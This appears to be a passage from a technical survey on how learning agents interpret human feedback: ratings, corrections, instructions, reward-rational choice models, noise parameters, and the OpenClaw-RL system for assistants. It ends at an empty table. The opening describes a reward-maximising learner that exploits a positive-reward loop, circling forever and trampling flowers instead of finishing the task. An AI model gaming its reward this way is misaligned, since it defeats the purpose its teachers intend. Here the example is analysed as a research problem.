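Each round earns 2 points and returns the dog to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight home is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, since the rewards end when the dog enters the house. Circling forever is worth 4.09, and a smaller circle, in which the dog leaves the flowerbeds after one tile, is worth 5.76. A dog that maximises rewards would therefore never go home and would trample the flowers on every round.

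The owner could break the loop by praising the dog only when it enters the house and still punishing steps into the flowerbeds. A reward-maximising dog would then learn the route, but a dog that looks for the meaning of each rating would not learn from this which steps along the path are right. Because ratings that suit one kind of learner fail with the other, a teacher's ratings show which kind the teacher has in mind.

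#### What people did

In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 dogs on a slider from a mild electric shock to treats. Each dog took one step, and together the steps covered every possible move. The participants also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of scolding and praise to no feedback, so the researchers could identify loops without assuming how much praise makes up for a scolding. By this measure, 36 of the 39 created at least one loop that their own answers implied a dog would want to repeat. The six-step circle earned 1.20 points on average.

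The labels on the slider made little difference. Of 80 new participants, half saw only physical treatment, from a shock to a biscuit, and half saw only words, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Loops were created by 36 of the 40 participants in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second. Similarly, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that their participants expected harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones, provided that the punishment communicated the message.

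Some of the ratings in the garden don't fit the communication account neatly. Fifteen participants rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the account predicts, but another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. Ho and colleagues had not expected this from either kind of teacher. They suggest these participants may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the way home.

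People also changed their ratings as a dog improved. In another experiment, a single dog improved over several days whatever the participants did, and then walked the six-step circle. The circle earned 0.67 points on average after two perfect days, but only 0.19 in a second version with seven perfect days, which was not significantly different from zero. The evidence against reinforcement is therefore weaker late in training, although the researchers tested only this one loop. After a week of perfect behaviour, participants still gave clearly positive ratings to the correct steps along the path. A teacher who thought in terms of incentives could have cut those ratings much sooner.

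If ratings are messages, they are more like instructions than they appear. When an owner gives her robot a thumbs up for fetching a tray, the rating depends on what the robot did, so it is evaluative by Sutton and Barto's test. But she means to convey a fact about the policy she prefers, and that fact was true before the robot moved.

### Several kinds of content in one sentence

Suppose the owner says, "You should have used the tray, glass breaks easily." Her feedback is evaluative because she implies that carrying the glasses by hand was a mistake, corrective because she names a better action, and descriptive because she states a fact that explains her preference.

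*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers and colleagues, 2020) divides what teachers say in free conversation into three kinds of content: evaluative (a judgment of what the learner did), imperative (which course of action to take) and descriptive (which features are desirable). In the experiment, 104 pairs of people played ten games each, and one person in each pair taught the other by sending messages. A program then classified the messages.

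| Content | Share of games in which the teacher used it |
|---|---|
| Evaluative | 63% |
| Descriptive | 34% |
| Imperative | 6% |

The shares add up to 103 percent, so teachers must have combined more than one kind in some games. The researchers also kept irrelevant messages and complaints about learners who did not listen, because real teachers send those too.

Teachers typically began with descriptive messages and switched to evaluative ones as the learner's score improved. The early descriptions served to correct specific behaviour, so they count here as descriptive in content and corrective in purpose. A classifier that uses only the words would label "the glasses matter more than the plates" a description, even if the owner said it because the robot had just put the plates away first.

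Imperatives were rare. The researchers attribute this to the task, because learners had to follow a whole route, and describing the best route is harder than saying what is worth collecting. In the mushroom experiment, where an instruction only had to name one mushroom, people often preferred instructions. How often people use a class of feedback therefore reflects what is easy to express in the task as much as how they like to teach.

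*LLF-Bench* (2023), a set of tasks for testing agents that learn from language, divides feedback differently. Four of its five types are defined by whether the feedback is about the past or the future and whether it is about something desirable or undesirable. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | "Fetching the tray was right, since it saved three trips" | "Carrying the glasses by hand was wrong, since you might have dropped one" |
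| Future | "Use the tray" | "Don't carry the glasses by hand" |

A designer can give the agent any combination of feedback types, or let the program select a random subset at each step. The designer can then test whether an agent learns from suggestions alone or needs to be told what it did wrong.

The grid has no single type for "you should have used the tray". The remark is about the past, but the two hindsight types cover only explanations of actions the agent took, and the robot didn't use the tray. To express the correction, a designer would have to combine negative hindsight about carrying the glasses by hand with a positive suggestion about the tray. This works only if there is another table to clear, because otherwise the suggestion has no future action to refer to, even though the owner's remark still makes sense. "Glass breaks easily" has no type of its own either, and would be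 the reason given in one of the explanations.

### Users' replies to chatbots

Users often react to a language-model assistant's answer in their next message, so collections of these conversations now hold a large amount of real feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines such reactions in two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. Its human-labelled sample includes 74 conversations from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Feedback was more frequent in WildChat at every stage of a conversation. The researchers also used a language model to detect feedback in a larger number of conversations.

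A negative reply in these conversations may reflect an unclear request or the assistant's refusal to answer, rather than the quality of its answer, and the paper checks for both explanations. Suppose a user asks for a program, receives one in Java and replies, "I need it in Python." The reply is a correction if the original request mentioned Python, but otherwise it is an instruction that the user forgot to give earlier. In the second case, a model that learns to treat its Java program as a mistake learns the wrong lesson, which is one way user feedback can be "noisy as a learning signal", in the words of the paper's subtitle.

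Researchers can avoid classifying feedback by asking only whether the assistant's next answer satisfies the user. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives annotators a conversation, the user's feedback and the revised answer, and asks them whether the revision resolved the feedback. Its guidelines treat critiques, corrections and requests the same way. In one example, a user asks the assistant to shorten a text and add a Spanish translation. If the assistant does only one of these, the annotator must answer "no".

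That rule gives a clear verdict on the revision, but it doesn't show which part of the message the assistant missed. An assistant that always shortens texts correctly and always forgets translations would get the same "no" as one that does the reverse. To train the assistant on each part of a user's reply separately, designers would need to know which part failed. "Make it shorter" is corrective because it gives a direction of change, like "further left", while the request for a translation may be a correction or a new task, depending on what the user first asked for.

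### Classifying the content instead of the signal

All of this suggests classifying the information that a signal carries, and allowing one signal to carry several kinds. Metz and colleagues' notation can express this if the translation step is allowed to produce more than one pair of a target and a value. The owner's sentence about the tray would become:

- (carry the glasses by hand, −1)
- (use the tray, 1)
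- (risk of knocking glass, negative)

The program could use the rating to adjust a reward, the correction to change the policy, and the fact about glass to choose gentler movements in tasks that don't involve a tray. Splitting the signal this way also works for an intervention, which suggests that things were going badly and shows what to do about it. It settles some of the surveys' disagreement over "you should have used the tray" too, because part of that remark belongs with ratings and part with demonstrations.

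The program may count the same judgement twice. Suppose it treats each of the first two pairs as evidence that multiplies the odds of the tray being the right choice by four. If the odds start even, one pair raises the probability to 0.80. Two pairs, treated as independent, raise the odds to 16 to 1 and the probability to 0.94. But the owner made only one judgement, so if she was mistaken about the tray, both pairs are wrong.

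The program still has to determine the signal's content, which is harder and requires a model of the teacher. In another invented example, the robot has just picked up a glass by hand, the tray is in front of it, and the owner presses +1. She might be approving of what the robot did or, like many of Sophie's players, pointing to the tray as the thing to pick up next. Before the press, the robot assigns equal probability to her preferring the tray and her preferring carrying by hand.

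| What the robot assumes about the owner | Chance of a +1 if she prefers carrying by hand | Chance of a +1 if she prefers the tray | Probability that she prefers the tray after the +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rates the last action | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| She points to the next object | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The same press is strong evidence against the tray under one assumption and moderate evidence for it under the other, so a robot that can't determine which assumption is right learns almost nothing from it. Classifying the content as "evaluative" or "instructive" doesn't help, because the robot can choose the label only after it has determined what the owner meant.

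Separate buttons reduce this uncertainty, but the instructions alone don't remove it. Sophie's players, for example, used feedback messages to give directions. The robot may learn more from signals that make sense under only one assumption, such as the rewards for the empty bowl. Suppose the owner presses +1 before the robot has done anything that evening. If an owner who points would do this 60 percent of the time and one who rates only 2 percent of the time, the probability that she is pointing rises from 0.5 to 0.97. If she then presses +1 after the robot picks up the glass, the probability that she prefers the tray would rise to 0.65.

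An estimate like this can go out of date because people also adapt to the learner. Many of Sophie's players stopped giving object rewards once they noticed the rewards had no special effect. If the robot ignores its owner's attempts to point for long enough, she may start using the button to rate its actions, just when the robot has become confident that she is pointing.

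## Treating every kind of feedback as a choice among options

The robot interpreted the owner's +1 by comparing how likely she was to press the button if she wanted one thing and if she wanted another. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies this reasoning to many kinds of feedback. It treats a signal as a choice from a set of options and assumes that people tend to pick options that lead to behaviour they value. The robot can then infer the reward function from the choice.

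A person can choose among options without seeing them all. An owner who compares two recordings has both in front of her, but one who switches the robot off has also chosen, because she could have let it continue.

### The formula

The probability that a person with reward function r picks the option c* from the choice set C is

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c*))) / Σ_c exp(β r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over every option c in C. The reward function r gives a number to a whole trajectory. Since a push or a sentence isn't a trajectory, the grounding function ψ maps each option to one. For example, it maps "off" to the robot's run up to that moment followed by standing still. A sentence such as "avoid the rug" fits many trajectories, so the formula uses their average reward.

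The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better options. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. This distribution adds the fewest further assumptions if all we know is how far a person's choices fall short of the best reward on average.

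To learn from a choice, the robot multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability that the human would make that choice under that reward function, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

### Three signals and two goals

In an invented example, a robot can put a glass down at any of four places in a row. Its owner wants the glass either on the tray or in the cupboard, and the robot initially gives each goal a probability of 0.5. The reward is 0 at the right place and falls by 1 for each place further away.

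| Where the glass ends up | Reward if she wants the tray | Reward if she wants the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Place 1, the table edge | −1 | −3 |
| Place 2, the tray | 0 | −2 |
| Place 3, the worktop | −1 | −1 |
| Place 4, the cupboard | −2 | 0 |

Let β be 1. Suppose first that the owner watches two runs, one ending at the tray and one at the worktop, and prefers the one ending at the tray. The probability of this answer is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 0.73 if she wants the tray and e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻¹) = 0.27 if she wants the cupboard.

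Now suppose the robot is about to put the glass down at the table edge and she pushes its arm to the tray. She could have pushed it to any other place or left it alone, so the choice set has four options. The probability of her push is e⁰ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.53 if she wants the tray and e⁻² / (e⁻³ + e⁻² + e⁻¹ + e⁰) = 0.09 if she wants the cupboard.

Finally, suppose she says "Put it on the tray" before the robot starts, and the only other thing she might have said is "Put it in the cupboard".

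| Signal | Options | Probability if she wants the tray | Probability if she wants the cupboard | New belief in the tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Two runs | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Correction | Four places | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Instruction | Two sentences | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

After the instruction, the cupboard still has a probability of 0.12 because people with a β of 1 often pick the worse option. At β = 3, that probability falls to 0.002. If the three signals are separate judgements, the robot can combine them by multiplying their odds to get 123 to 1 in favour of the tray.

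The preference has the smallest effect only because of the runs she compared. If one run had ended at the tray and the other in the cupboard, her answer would have raised the belief to 0.88, as the instruction did. Both signals would then be choices between the same trajectories, and the formula does not depend on whether she chose by pointing at a recording or by speaking.

### Turning a correction into a preference

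Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a correction as a change that makes a segment preferable to the original. If ξ is the robot's segment and Δξ the change, then

ξ + Δξ ≻ ξ

where ≻ means "is preferred to". They train a reward model on this pair just as they would on a comparison. Jeon and colleagues call this case an "improvement" and list it separately from corrections, because its choice set contains only the original and the improved trajectory.

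In the example, the owner's push becomes "the tray is better than the table edge". That is true for both goals, since the cupboard is also closer to the tray than to the edge. The preference has probability 0.73 under either goal, so the robot's belief stays at 0.50 instead of rising to 0.86. The conversion loses the fact that she stopped at the tray when she could have gone further.

This loss can be useful. If the arm is heavy and she gives up halfway to the cupboard, the four-place choice set leads the robot to infer the wrong goal, while the comparison in the pair is still correct. The conversion therefore suits corrections that improve the robot's behaviour without making it optimal, as people's corrections often seem to do.

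Metz, Geiszl and colleagues also turn demonstrations into preferences, by ranking them above random behaviour. Their simulated demonstrations and corrections use the same expert trajectories and differ only in what those trajectories are ranked above. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) similarly interprets many types of feedback as orderings. In *MAVRL* (2026), Baur, Metz and colleagues object that converting all feedback into preferences can hide information specific to each type, and that some feedback can't be converted at all.

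### Whether only the options and their grounding differ

Jeon and colleagues' framework suggests that evaluative, corrective and instructive feedback differ only in choice set and grounding. The table lists the choice set and grounding that Jeon and colleagues assign to several signals.

| Signal | Choice set | What the options map to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two runs shown | The runs themselves |
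| Reward or punishment | +1 and −1 | The robot's run for +1, the run the person expected for −1 |
| Push on the arm | Every possible push | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Demonstration | Every possible run | The runs themselves |
| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person might give | All runs that fit the words, equally weighted |
| Switching off | "Off" and doing nothing | The run so far followed by standing still, or the full run |

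The claim accounts well for the difference between an instruction and a spoken correction. Suppose the owner says "Put it on the tray" only after seeing the robot head for the table edge. She could also have said nothing, so silence joins the choice set, with a grounding of place 1. The belief in the tray then rises to 0.85 instead of 0.88. If she wanted the tray, the edge would be only one place off and she might have said nothing, so her speaking is slight evidence for the cupboard.

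Ratings fit less well because the robot needs to know what the person expected to interpret a thumbs up or down. When the glass lands on the tray, a thumbs up raises the belief in the tray to 0.73 if the owner expected the worktop, but leaves it at 0.50 if she expected the table edge. This dependence on expectations agrees with the evidence that people rate behaviour relative to a standard, but the robot can't learn the standard from the rating alone.

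Scores from 1 to 10 are even harder to treat as a choice among options. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues map every score to the trajectory that received it. All ten options then have the same reward, so the formula gives each score a probability of one in ten whatever the person wants, and the robot could learn nothing from it. In practice they train the reward model to predict the score directly instead of using the formula. Baur and colleagues use a different statistical model, in which a person gives a score of 7 if the trajectory's reward, plus some noise, falls between two thresholds. The thresholds for the different scores need not be evenly spaced. Neither method treats the score as an option that leads to good behaviour, so the claim that every kind of feedback is a choice among options fails for scores as it stands.

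Researchers also model the off switch in different ways. Jeon and colleagues give the person two options, stopping the robot or letting it continue, so when she stops it, the robot learns that stopping was better than continuing. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead include every moment when the person could have stopped the robot, and assume that she saw its whole plan beforehand. The robot can then also learn that stopping earlier or later would have been worse.

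Baur and colleagues do without a choice set and model the chance of a stop at step τ as

1 − exp(−λ Σₜ ρ^(τ−t) Δₜ)

where the sum runs over the steps up to τ. Δₜ is how much worse the action at step t was than the best one, λ is how unforgiving the person is, and ρ, between 0 and 1, gives older mistakes less weight. If every action falls short by 0.2, with λ at 0.5 and ρ at 0.9, the chance of a stop is 10 percent at the first step, 17 percent at the second and 24 percent at the third. This model matches the evidence that people intervene after progress has stalled better than a single choice between "off" and doing nothing does.

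### When the robot assumes the wrong options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examine what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

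The same error can affect how the robot interprets the push. If the owner could reach only as far as the tray, she could choose only between the table edge and the tray, so her push gives no evidence about the cupboard. A robot that assumes she could reach all four places would still raise its belief in the tray to 0.86.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds with a goal and patches of lava. The robot tended to be overconfident when the set of options it assumed was only part of the person's real set, and underconfident when the assumed set was larger. However, the example of the owner with the short reach shows that a larger set can also cause overconfidence. The median loss from a wrong set was zero because the robot often chose the same route anyway. The worst losses occurred when each set contained options that the other lacked and the person didn't have the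 best option.

They also tested a more realistic error, in which the person assumes a demonstration has to end at the goal. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so she didn't consider it and demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot learned from her demonstration as if she had rejected the better route, and earned 0.666 less reward than it would have with the right choice set.

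Some errors in the robot's assumed set of options cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove this for cases where the person would pick the same option from the real set and the assumed one, and where each set is equally likely to be mistaken for the other. A designer can't count on these conditions, but can show people the options, as in a comparison. The robot can also fall back on a safe policy if a person does something outside the assumed set.

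A choice set can also be too small if it leaves out other kinds of feedback. If the owner could have pushed the arm but switched the robot off, she probably thought that no push would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues call the decision about which kind of feedback to give the "meta-choice" and model it with the same formula and a separate rationality parameter. In their simulations, a robot that took the unused kind of feedback into account learned more about the reward. But if people pick the kind of feedback at random, assuming that they chose it for a reason misleads the robot, so Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption when people seem to choose poorly.

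### Different amounts of noise

Researchers often use one fixed value of β, such as 1, for every type of feedback. In the two-goal example, the first preference multiplies the odds in favour of the tray by e^β, which is about 1.1 if β is 0.1 and about 22,000 if β is 10. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who gave poor demonstrations (β of 0.1) but made reliable comparisons (β of 10), and they set β to 1 for stopping the robot. They chose these values for the simulation and did not measure them in real people.

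They also ran a study in which seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions on a grid of coloured squares. Participants demonstrated routes by steering a marker with arrow keys at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding if they pressed nothing. They had unlimited time for comparisons. The researchers estimated β for each type of feedback from four reward functions, then tested what a robot could learn about the fifth.

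| Source of feedback | p-value for fitted β against β = 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Either, chosen by the robot | 0.0001 |

Fitting β significantly improved learning from demonstrations, especially when the robot chose what to ask for. It made little difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The researchers had deliberately made demonstrations harder, so the study shows that noise can differ between types of feedback, but not that demonstrations are noisier in general.

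Overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it. If the owner wants the glass in the cupboard but accidentally pushes it only as far as the tray, a robot that assumes a β of 1 gives the cupboard a 14 percent chance. With a β of 3, it gives the cupboard a 0.3 percent chance and needs much more evidence to correct the mistake. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose a low value if they can't estimate β accurately.

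A fitted β can also compensate for some systematic errors. For a simulated person who was short-sighted and gave too much weight to intense moments, fitting β reduced regret from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than random. A robot that knew the exact biases had a regret of 0.05. Fitting β didn't help when the simulated person was too optimistic about what would happen.

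The noise level can change which type of feedback is most informative. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, where people made no mistakes, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons became better later. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons revealed more than demonstrations when the person was equally erratic at both. A demonstrator can choose from many uninformative routes that a comparison can leave out.

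Jeon and colleagues' formula for combining feedback gives each type its own β, so it can allow for these differences. But the claim then has to include noise as a third difference between the classes. Measuring the noise is also awkward, because in Ghosal and colleagues' method people have to pursue a reward function that the robot already knows.

### Teaching and exploration

The formula assumes that people choose feedback for the reward of the behaviour it maps to. But a teacher might choose it for what the robot will learn. For example, an owner could show that a vase matters by pushing the arm in a much wider arc than she wants it to follow every day. A robot that assumes the arc is close to the path she prefers will overestimate how far to stay from vases. People who use rewards to communicate depart from the formula in a similar way.

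Jeon and colleagues have a partial answer for language. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have said so. A robot that considers what else the person could have said can rule out this literal but unhelpful interpretation. However, the formula still assumes that the speaker chooses a sentence based on the reward of the trajectories that fit it, not on how much the robot would learn from it.

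*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) keeps the formula for each individual choice and adds teaching elsewhere, by selecting the environments and pieces of feedback that reveal most about the reward. This suits a designer who can select the training material in advance. It doesn't solve the problem of the exaggerated arc, where the teacher changes the behaviour itself to make a point.

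Advice can also be about exploration and give no direct information about reward. Suppose the owner says "Try the worktop" because she wants the robot to find out whether a glass stands safely there. If the robot assumes that she could have named any of the four places, the formula lowers its belief in the tray from 0.50 to 0.45, although she has given no opinion on where the glass belongs.

Jeon and colleagues mention a variant of their formalism that maps options to single actions and judges them by their long-term value. It would help with advice such as "fetch the tray", which brings reward only later. But it still treats the advised action as a good one, and an experiment can be worthwhile even if the action turns out badly. To model advice to experiment as a choice, the robot would have to estimate how much it would learn from each option and how useful that knowledge would be later.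 Jeon and colleagues accept that their formalism won't apply to all types of feedback, and this kind of advice seems to be one of the exceptions.

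## Experiments that compare the classes

Few researchers have trained the same agent on ratings, corrections and instructions to compare how much it learns from each. If the class of a signal determined how much the agent learns, these experiments should consistently rank the classes in the same order. The experiments also differ in who or what does the teaching. Some use a program, which makes large experiments possible but leaves out human effort and most human error. Others use people, usually only a few and on a simple task.

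### Six types of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues compared six types of feedback in ten simulated environments. In six, the agent had to learn to move a jointed body, such as a two-legged walker or a "half-cheetah". One involved a robot arm, and three involved driving in traffic.

For each environment they first trained expert agents and kept the best four. They then recorded segments of up to 50 steps from different stages of training, so that the recordings ranged from clumsy to skilled. A program that knew the true reward produced the feedback:

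- **Ratings.** It divided the range of total rewards into ten equal bands and scored each segment from 1 to 10.
- **Comparisons.** It preferred the segment with the higher total and left out pairs that were nearly equal.
- **Corrections.** It put the experts in the state where a segment began, let them act, and kept their best attempt if it beat the original.
- **Demonstrations.** It used the same expert attempts without the originals.
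- **Descriptions.** It sorted similar combinations of state and action into 10,000 groups and gave each group its average reward.
- **Descriptive preferences.** It stated which of two such groups had the higher reward.

The first two types are evaluative. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues call corrections and demonstrations instructional. For each type, a neural network learned to predict rewards from 10,000 items of feedback. A new agent then learned from the predicted rewards alone.

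Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did better in the swimmer environment. Ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations did not rank in a consistent order. In three environments, some types of feedback brought the new agent up to the experts' level. In others, such as the swimmer and the four-legged "ant", the agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Comparisons, the type that developers use most, never had a clear advantage.

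The success of descriptions may owe more to their granularity than to their class. A description gave the exact reward for a single step. A rating gave a single mark on a ten-point scale to as many as 50 steps together, and the network had to infer how much each step had contributed. To supply such descriptions, a person would have to put a number on 10,000 kinds of situation, and Metz, Geiszl and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them from people would be difficult.

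They also measured how closely the predicted rewards followed the true ones. In the locomotion tasks, the match was close for every feedback type except corrections and demonstrations. But a close match did not mean the agent learned well. Humanoid agents came near the experts' level with predictions that matched the true reward poorly, while the ant did badly with predictions that matched it well. An agent needs a reward function that favours the right choices, which a function can do even if its values are inaccurate.

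#### Noise and combinations

The researchers added noise of comparable strength to every feedback type to imitate human error. The noise shifted ratings to nearby values, flipped comparisons mostly when the two segments had similar rewards, and distorted the recorded states and actions in demonstrations. It reduced the match with the true reward least for descriptions and more for ratings and comparisons. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect that it kept the network from overfitting to pairs that were almost equal.

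Testing the types of feedback with equal noise shows which is most impaired by a given amount of error. But people can make more errors with one type than with another, as they did in Ghosal and colleagues' study, and the test doesn't measure that difference.

Combining the types had mixed results. When the researchers averaged the predictions of all six networks, the half-cheetah did as well as with the best single type, but the walker did no better than the average of the single types. In an earlier half-cheetah trial with five types and feedback on single steps, every pair of types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections had done worst on their own in that trial, and combinations of three types also did better without them.

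#### What a simulated teacher leaves out

The comparison gives every type of feedback the same number of labels, but a person's time is limited and some types take longer to give. If rating a clip takes five seconds and correcting it takes a minute, 10,000 ratings take about 14 hours and 10,000 corrections take about 167. A teacher could make only 833 corrections in those 14 hours, so a fair comparison by time would give corrections a twelfth as many labels as ratings.

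The simulated teacher was also better at giving some types of feedback than others. Its ratings came from the true reward, but its corrections came from experts that had learned the task imperfectly. The four walker experts, for instance, scored between 3,717 and 5,860. An agent trained on the corrections could therefore learn the experts' weaknesses, which would not affect an agent trained on the ratings.

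Finally, the program rated segments by their total reward, whereas people's standards shifted with the virtual dog. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues also explored ratings based on how far a segment falls short of what an expert would have achieved. They consider this closer to human behaviour, but their main results use total reward. The experiments show that an agent can learn from all six types of feedback, but they provide little evidence about which type would make the best use of a person's time.

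### Ratings and recommendations from people

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, studied the teachers rather than the agents. Twenty university students with no machine learning experience each trained an agent on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to build speed. The best policy is to keep accelerating in the direction of travel until the car stops, then accelerate the other way. The researchers explained this to the students beforehand.

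Ten participants rated the agent's last action by pressing a key to agree or disagree, which raised or lowered the agent's reward by 1. The other ten recommended "left" or "right" for the next action, and the agent followed their advice. Both groups had half a second per step to respond, though they could adjust this interval, and they stopped when they thought the agent had learned or when they got tired.

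| Measure | Recommendations compared with ratings | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of signals that were correct | Almost twice as high | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Number of steps with a signal | More than twice as high | 0.037 |
| Share of steps with a signal | Almost twice as high | 0.110 |
| Participants' score for how well the agent followed advice | Higher | 0.115 |

Bignold and colleagues treated all four differences as significant because they set the threshold at 0.1146, which is also the p-value in the last row. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the first two are significant. They conclude that people who give recommendations are willing to help for longer, but they base this on the number of steps with a signal, not on minutes. Participants in both groups were mostly content with the time they had spent.

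If recommendations were almost twice as accurate as ratings, then ratings can't have been right much more than half the time, which is about as good as guessing. This needs an explanation, because the participants knew the solution.

Bignold and colleagues suspect that many ratings came one step too late. Suppose an untrained agent picks at random among its three actions (left, right and coasting), one of which is best. If a participant judges one action correctly but the program attaches the judgement to the next, the judgement is still right when both actions were best or neither was, which has a probability of 1/9 + 4/9 = 56 percent. A late recommendation usually stays correct, because the car should keep accelerating in the same direction for many steps. Recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, which is consistent with this explanation.

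The result therefore depends on the task and the interface. If the best action changed at every step, late recommendations would be wrong too. If the agent paused for each rating, or the program spread ratings over recent actions as TAMER does, ratings might be much more accurate. Participants who gave recommendations also had an easier job, since they could watch the direction of travel and ignore what the agent had chosen.

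Bignold and colleagues did not aim to compare how well the agents learned, and they cite Griffith and colleagues' simulations for that comparison. They describe Advise, an algorithm in those simulations, as receiving recommendations. But Advise interprets right/wrong ratings as evidence about the policy, so the simulations compare two ways of using ratings.

#### Frustration

In the *Newtonian Action Advice* experiment, the same people trained two agents, one through verbal advice about actions and one through critique, which it interpreted by Policy Shaping. They found the agent that took advice less frustrating, clearer, more intelligent, quicker to use their input and better at completing the task as they intended, and all these differences were statistically significant. It also trained faster, finished each episode in fewer steps and earned more reward. Participants gave both agents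 about the same amount of input, so here, unlike in the Mountain Car trial, that can't explain the difference.

Action advice might frustrate people less than criticism because the agent responds to it sooner. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, by Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, attributes the lower frustration to the advice's immediate effect on what the agent does. A person who says "left" and sees the agent go left knows the advice was received, but one who presses a button to criticise a move may see no change until the agent is next in the same situation. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* cites an earlier finding that quick responses and adherence to advice were highly correlated with teachers' satisfaction. The researchers expected this to change when the teacher or agent has only a partial view of the situation.

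Agents can respond quickly to ratings as well as to instructions. The version of Sophie that undid its last action after a punishment responded immediately and visibly to a rating. An agent that stored every instruction for later use and carried on with its current action would probably frustrate its teacher. Changing how an agent responds may reduce teachers' frustration as much as asking them for a different class of feedback.

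### A score and a hint from the same reply

Users of language-model assistants often rate and correct an answer in one message. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts the rating and the correction separately and trains the assistant on both. The system works with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and learns while people use it.

1. The assistant answers or calls a tool, and the system records what happens next, such as the user's reply or an error message.
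2. A second language model, the judge, turns this into a score: +1 if the action seems to have succeeded, −1 if it seems to have failed, and 0 if the outcome is unclear. When the judge scores the same action several times, the majority counts.
3. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a useful correction. "You should have checked the file first" does, while "thanks, looks good" does not. If there is one, the judge writes it up as a hint of one to three sentences.
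4. The training program uses the score as a reward, which makes every part of the answer more likely after +1 and less likely after −1.
5. It adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each word. It then trains the model to write more like this without the hint.

The last step is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's probabilities. Researchers call it self-distillation because the "teacher" is normally the same model with the hint added to its input. The hint gives separate information about each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

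The two signals enter a single loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

L = w₁ L_score + w₂ L_hint

Both weights are 1 in the experiments, and the second term is zero when there is no hint. At each position in the answer, the program considers the four tokens that the model was most likely to write. For each such token v, it calculates

A(v) = w(v) × clip( ln [ p_hint(v) / p(v) ], −1, 1 )

where p(v) and p_hint(v) are the token's probabilities without and with the hint, and w(v) is p(v) rescaled so that the four add up to 1. The clip function limits the logarithm to the range from −1 to 1, so that a few extreme values can't dominate the training. Tokens with a positive A become more likely.

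In an invented example, a user asks what a file contains, and the assistant makes up an answer that begins with "The". The user replies, "You should have checked the file first."

| First token | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| "It" | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.23 |
| "Let" | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| "Opening" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

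A score of −1 would also make "The" less likely, but it would not favour "Let" (as in "Let me open the file") over "It". A rating and a correction differ in this way at every token in the answer.

The two signals, the score and the hint, overlap more than the separate terms suggest. The judge is instructed to treat any request for a change as negative feedback, so a message that yields a hint will usually yield a −1 as well, and the model then learns twice from a single judgement. Under the same rule, if a user forgets to ask for Python, receives a Java program and then asks for Python, the Java program gets a −1 even though it met the request as written.

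#### Score alone, hint alone and both

Wang and colleagues tested the system on school mathematics problems with three simulated users, all played by a language model. The student wanted homework answers without the marks of AI writing, such as bold text and numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments of at least 100 tokens. The teacher wanted warm comments with phrases like "well done".

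The first message in each session did not mention these preferences. The researchers counted how many sessions it took until the assistant's first response satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. The table gives averages over five trials, both for one model that served all three users and for a separate model for each user.

| User | Shared: both signals | Shared: score alone | Shared: hint alone | Separate: both signals | Separate: score alone | Separate: hint alone |
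|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
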